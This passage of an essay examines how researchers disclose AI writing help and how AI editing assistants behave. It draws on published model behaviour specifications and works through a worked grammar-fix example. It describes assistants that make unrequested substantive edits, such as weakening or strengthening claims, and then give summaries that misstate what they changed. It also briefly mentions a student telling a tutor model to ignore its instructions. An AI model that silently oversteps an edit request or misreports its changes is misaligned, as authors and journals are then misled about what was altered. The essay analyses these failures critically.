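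The comparison with conflict-of-interest declarations answers Turner's point about enforcement. Dishonest authors can hide a conflict of interest too, and few people would abolish the declarations for that reason. The comparison works less well for polishing, because readers who learn that a drug company paid for a study know which way the findings might lean, but they can't infer that from a note that ChatGPT improved the English.

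Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, thinks journals should be stricter. He told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he rejects He and Bu's description of authors who don't disclose as cautious, and he called failing to disclose "a lie". Calling it a lie is too harsh on authors who believed an exemption covered their edits, and there must be many of them, since 74% of researchers are unsure of the rules. But Glynn also wants publishers to remove that excuse by ending exemptions for "light editing", which he says has no clear boundaries.

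Krumholz and Glynn would both spare authors from classifying their edits, because JACC does not ask authors to disclose writing help and Glynn would have them disclose all of it. Resnik and Hosseini take a middle position and would require disclosure when AI makes decisions that directly affect the results, or when it generates or analyses content, data or images. Authors would not have to mention spelling corrections, but someone would again have to decide whether a rewritten paragraph counts as generated content.

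The precision Leung requests would improve any of these rules. A sentence such as "Claude corrected the grammar in the discussion, and we compared every change with our draft" takes little longer to write than "we used AI". Reviewers would learn from it that the authors looked for altered claims, which they can't learn from a ticked box or a detector's score, though they would still have to take the authors' word for it.

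## What should an assistant do when an edit would change the meaning?

An author can describe AI help precisely only if she knows what the assistant did to her text. She can compare drafts to find out, but it would be easier if the assistant told her, and easier still if it changed her claims only when she wanted it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their assistants should behave, and both documents cover editing.

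### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving just one could be too literal. A user who asks to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so making substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

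Claude should consider why the user is asking. Someone who asks it to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it doesn't necessarily have to fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to do it the user's way. This suggests that an assistant correcting grammar should point out an exaggerated claim and let the author decide whether to change it.

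An assistant can probably polish a claim that is likely to be false without being dishonest. Askell and colleagues apply Claude's honesty rules only to sincere assertions, in which the speaker personally presents something as true. If a user requests a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying, because both sides know that the essay doesn't directly express Claude's views. An edited paragraph seems similar, because the author will publish it as her own claim. But a note saying "I only corrected the grammar" is Claude's own assertion, and it is false if Claude also removed a "may".

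Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions. Askell and colleagues consider a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unasked more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. Similarly, an assistant that deletes "may" from an author's sentence has made a decision for her unless she told it to delete the word.

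OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, addresses editing more directly. Under its "Avoid overstepping" rule, an assistant that transforms a text, such as by translating or reformatting it, should change only what the user asked. In a chat, it may tell the user that the text needs other changes. If a program will process the output, the assistant should follow the instruction without comment.

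For example, a user might have code that should find the smallest number in a list. It starts from zero and looks for anything lower, so it wrongly returns zero if every number is positive. The user asks the assistant only to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds. A good reply adds the labels without fixing the fault, then explains the fault and suggests a fix. But if a developer has asked for only the code, a good reply leaves the fault in without mentioning it.

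Saying nothing could be risky with prose. If a publisher ran accepted manuscripts through a model and printed the results, nobody would know if the model couldn't interpret a sentence. But developers can give an assistant a way to raise questions. A coding app in another of OpenAI's examples has a separate function for them, and a publisher's system could collect author queries the same way.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some default rules change only if someone explicitly overrides them, while others can change in response to hints from the context. The rule against overstepping requires an explicit override, but the advice on when to ask questions can adapt to context. So if an author seems to be in a hurry, the assistant can reasonably ask fewer questions, but it can't treat her hurry as permission to edit more.

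OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, from December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on transforming text, but the August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

These documents describe what the developers want, and models don't always comply. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says that training may lag behind updates or teach a model something unintended. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance with the Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

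Those averages cover everything from dangerous chemistry to tone, so a model could score well and still over-edit. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports significant gaps in the evidence on whether models follow such documents.

People seem to like the rule against overstepping. OpenAI compared people's views with rankings by a model that applied the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement on this rule was high.

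### How much to change

Neither company gives a full procedure for editing, but their principles and the practice of human editors suggest one. The assistant first has to work out what level of edit the author wants, and her request is usually the best evidence.

| Request | What the assistant can change | What it should leave alone or ask about |
|---|---|---|
| "Fix the grammar" | Spelling, punctuation and agreement | Clumsy but correct sentences, and exaggerated claims |
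| "Tighten this" | Repetition and filler | Hedges, conditions and citations |
| "Make it flow" | Sentence length and rhythm | Links that add a claim, such as "because" |
| "Rewrite this" | Any of the wording | Claims, numbers and attributions |

An edit that seems only to improve flow can change the meaning. For example, changing "Attendance rose. The school hired a nurse" to "Attendance rose because the school hired a nurse" makes the text smoother but adds the claim that hiring the nurse caused the rise.

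If the author says she is editing her own section of an English Wikipedia article, the assistant should take "improve this" to mean basic copyedits, because the site allows nothing more from AI. She may also have unstated preferences, such as British spelling or using one technical term throughout. The assistant should follow these, just as Askell and colleagues expect Claude not to switch a user's program to another coding language.

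If a request could mean either a light or a heavy edit, the light one is the safer guess. The author can ask for more in one message, but would have to find and undo any unwanted changes from a heavy edit.

When an edit would change the meaning, the assistant should make the smallest change that solves the problem, because the author has to check every additional change. But moving the comma in "Walking daily, memory loss slowed" isn't enough. The sentence doesn't identify who walked, so the assistant has to recast it.

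An assistant should make corrections in the text but put suggestions in a note. Authors don't always read edits closely, so they may accept a suggestion made directly in the text without noticing it. A suggestion in a note takes effect only if the author adopts it. For example, an assistant can change "there" to "their" in the text, but should put advice to cut a paragraph in a note.

### Questions, warnings and a usable summary

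If a sentence has two readings that make different claims, the assistant should ask which one the author meant. OpenAI wants its models to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking, and often to guess and state the assumption. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for the city in New York and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester.

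An author may paste an edited paragraph straight into her paper without reading the assistant's note underneath, so a wrong guess about her meaning could end up in print. If an edit would change a sentence's meaning, the assistant should leave that sentence unchanged and ask about it, but it can edit the rest in the same reply. OpenAI also recommends asking and working at the same time where possible.

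A draft may contain a slip that reverses its meaning. If a doctor argues against bed rest throughout a page but ends it with "Bed rest speeds recovery", she probably meant to write that it doesn't. The assistant should ask before changing the sentence, because she might be quoting a view she rejects.

If an author asks for a shorter abstract, the assistant should tell her which claims it dropped. It should report every change to a hedge, causal claim, scope or number, even one that looks harmless, and list these before any comma changes. OpenAI similarly asks that when a model's actions have many side effects the user might not expect, the model give the main points first and a detailed record on request.

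Finally, the assistant should summarise the edit in a form that the author can use in a disclosure. The summary should describe what the assistant did, which may differ from what she asked for:

> Claude corrected the grammar throughout the discussion, shortened two sentences, and changed "may" to "can" in the last one.

If she restores the "may", she can delete the last part and use the rest. The assistant shouldn't add "The authors checked every change", even though that sentence would make the disclosure more useful, because only she knows whether it is true.

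### "Just fix the grammar"

Suppose an author pastes in this paragraph about an imaginary study and asks the assistant to just fix the grammar:

> We offered free breakfasts at twelve primary schools for a year and compared there attendance with that of twelve similar schools. The school with incomplete registers are not in our figures. Pupils at the breakfast schools was absent less often. This prove that free breakfasts improve attendance.

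A poor reply might say "I've corrected the grammar" and return this:

> For one year, we provided free breakfasts at twelve primary schools and compared their attendance with that of twelve similar schools. Our figures exclude the school with incomplete registers. Pupils at the breakfast schools had fewer absences, suggesting that free breakfasts may improve attendance.

This reads well, but the assistant has decided that exactly one school had incomplete registers. The author wrote "school" but also "are", so she may have meant several. If three schools are missing from the figures, the paper now gives the wrong number.

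The assistant has also weakened the conclusion from "prove" to "suggesting" and "may". The weaker claim is probably better science, but the author didn't ask for it. If she chose at random which schools got breakfasts, she might have good reason to make a stronger claim. And because the note mentions only grammar, she may tell a journal in good faith that AI corrected her grammar, when it also changed her main conclusion.

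A better reply would return this:

> We offered free breakfasts at twelve primary schools for a year and compared their attendance with that of twelve similar schools. The school with incomplete registers are not in our figures. Pupils at the breakfast schools were absent less often. This proves that free breakfasts improve attendance.

It would add a short note:

> I corrected "there", "was" and "prove". I left the second sentence alone because it needs either "school … is" or "schools … are". Is one school missing from your figures, or several? "Proves" may also be too strong, especially if you didn't choose at random which schools got breakfasts. "Suggests" would be safer.

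The better reply leaves a mistake in the text, which may look like a failure to do the job. The assistant could have avoided the question by writing "Our figures leave out any school with incomplete registers", which is grammatical and fits any number of schools. But that wording hides how many are missing and implies that the author applied a general rule, which she may not have done.

If she answers "three" and wants to keep "proves", the assistant should write "The schools with incomplete registers are not in our figures" and leave the conclusion unchanged. She could then truthfully report that the assistant corrected only her grammar.

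### Rewrites, rules and false descriptions

Some authors want a complete rewrite, and an assistant can usually provide one. Askell and colleagues object to models that do a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. So an assistant with reservations about a rewrite shouldn't return a light edit and imply it is the best it can do.

After a rewrite, the assistant should compare the claims in the new text with those in the original and report any that it dropped, added, strengthened or weakened. A list of changed words is useless here because almost every word is new. The assistant should also call the result a rewrite in its summary.

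The choice is harder when a rule forbids the edit. Suppose a student pastes in her university's rule, which lets proofreaders point out errors but not rewrite anything, and then asks the assistant to rewrite her essay. She may not have noticed the conflict. The assistant should point it out and offer the help the rule allows, such as marking each unclear sentence and explaining what is wrong with it.

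If she still wants the rewrite, the two developers' documents don't make clear what the assistant should do. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives, but her mark also matters to the examiners and other students. OpenAI's models must not facilitate illicit behaviour, though it is unclear whether this includes breaking a university's rules. The models should otherwise comply with requests, and they must not act as enforcers of laws or morality.

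The assistant seems right to decline here, because the student has shown it the rule and a rewrite would defeat the rule's purpose. If a journal only required her to disclose the rewrite, the assistant could do it and remind her to disclose it.

A university could avoid some of this uncertainty by supplying its own assistant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but not solutions, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. An editing assistant could likewise mark errors without rewriting, and it wouldn't have to guess what the university allows.

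An author may also ask an assistant that has rewritten most of her paper to draft a false disclosure saying she used AI only for proofreading. Claude's honesty rules don't settle whether it should help, because the author would be making the statement. Askell and colleagues leave such requests to Claude's rules on avoiding harm. OpenAI's default rule against misleading people covers third parties, but a user can explicitly override it. OpenAI also warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

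The harm may be modest, but declining barely inconveniences the author, since a true statement can be just as short. The journal also has few other ways to find out what the AI did. So the assistant should decline to write the false version and offer an accurate one, such as "Claude rewrote the introduction and discussion from our draft to make them clearer."

OpenAI recommends a similar approach when a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse to help with the signature but offer other help with the claim.

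The assistant shouldn't accuse the author of anything. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best for the whole group. Many of them would probably think any help with language counts as proofreading, and others would fear reviewers would mark them down. Both groups would benefit from an explanation of the difference and an accurate statement that presents their own work fairly. The few who intend to deceive the journal can write a false statement without the assistant's help.

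If the author later asks, "You only proofread this, didn't you?", the assistant should say that it rewrote most of the paper. That answer is the assistant's own assertion, so the honesty rules apply directly.

### Edits over a long session

An author might tell the assistant to keep all her hedges, then ask for a punchier ending an hour later. When instructions conflict, both companies generally give priority to the later one. But an ending can be punchier without being more certain, so the second request doesn't clearly cancel the first. The assistant should look for other ways to add punch, such as shorter sentences, and ask before removing a hedge.

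The assistant may also have lost the first instruction. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, and that users may not know which parts the model can still use. The author's original draft is likely to be near the start, so she should save it in a separate file and give it to the assistant again when she wants a final summary.

That summary should compare the original draft with the final version. Adding up the notes from each round can be misleading. If the assistant deletes an example in the second round and restores it in the fifth, the notes list two changes although the text is the same as in the original. If the assistant strengthens a claim gradually over several rounds, the notes can make the overall change look minor.

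### Would authors tolerate this?

An assistant that asks about every sentence would soon become tiresome. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary caveats, and unnecessary questions on simple tasks, among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. A question is worth asking when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assistant would guess wrong, L is the time the author would lose to that mistake, and c is the time she would need to answer the question. Suppose the assistant has a 40% chance of guessing wrong about the missing schools, and the author would need 30 minutes to correct the error. Guessing would then take 12 minutes of her time on average, while answering takes a few seconds. With an optional comma, L is almost zero, so the assistant should decide without asking.

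Questions also become less useful the more an assistant asks. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. An assistant that asks three questions together at the end of an edit is more likely to get careful answers than one that interrupts 30 times.

Warnings about strong claims can seem paternalistic too. The breakfast study's author may know exactly how strong "proves" is and want to keep it. OpenAI advises its models to raise such concerns briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. An assistant should therefore question "proves" only once. Quietly softening every confident sentence would be more paternalistic than a warning, because the author would get no chance to object.

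An assistant usually can't verify which rules apply to an author. It may not know whether she is a student, and its information about journal policies may be out of date, since PLOS and Springer Nature both changed theirs in 2026. So unless the assistant can look up the current policy, it should suggest that she check it.

An assistant can generally accept what an author says about the rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to be more cautious. If the author says that her journal forbids rewriting, there is little risk in believing her. If she says that her supervisor has approved a rewrite, the assistant can usually believe that too. If she is lying, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to her.

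The assistant also shouldn't make an author prove that a paragraph isn't coursework before helping to make it clearer. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions just to decide whether to refuse.

### Checking the assistant's account

This depends on the assistant describing its edits correctly, and it may not. If a model drops "may" by accident, it could easily leave the change out of its summary too. In August and colleagues' test, the GPT-4o tool flagged none of the unclear passages, although its prompt included an instruction to flag them. A wrong summary may be worse than none if the author trusts it and doesn't check the text.

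An ordinary comparison program can find the changes more reliably, because it lists every word that differs between two versions. An editing product could run one automatically and have the model explain the complete list. The program could also put changes to numbers and to words such as "may", "not", "all" and "because" at the top. The breakfast author who received the poor reply would then see immediately that "may" was new.

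Checking for a fixed list of words would probably miss the change from an uncertain number of schools to exactly one, because "school" appears in both versions. It would also be little help after a full rewrite. A second model could compare the claims instead, but it may misjudge small changes in certainty, so a clean result would be encouraging but wouldn't prove that the meaning is unchanged.

Preventing unwanted changes is better than finding them afterwards. To correct grammar, an author could use a specialised minimal-edit system, or give a general model strict instructions and accept that it will miss more errors. In Belem and colleagues' tests, instructions only partly prevented unwanted changes to hedges.

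| Remedy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit system | Grammar and spelling | Can't tighten or restructure a text |
| Tracked changes | Light edits | Authors may accept them all without reading |
| Automatic list of changed hedges, negations and numbers | Light and medium edits | Misses changes made in other words |
| Second model that compares claims | Rewrites | May misjudge small changes in meaning |

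These remedies work better together. For a grammar edit, an author could use a minimal-edit system and then check any changes to hedges and numbers. For a rewrite, she could have a second model compare the claims, and then she could read the new version against her draft. She would still have to answer the question about the missing schools herself, because comparing the two texts cannot show how many there were.
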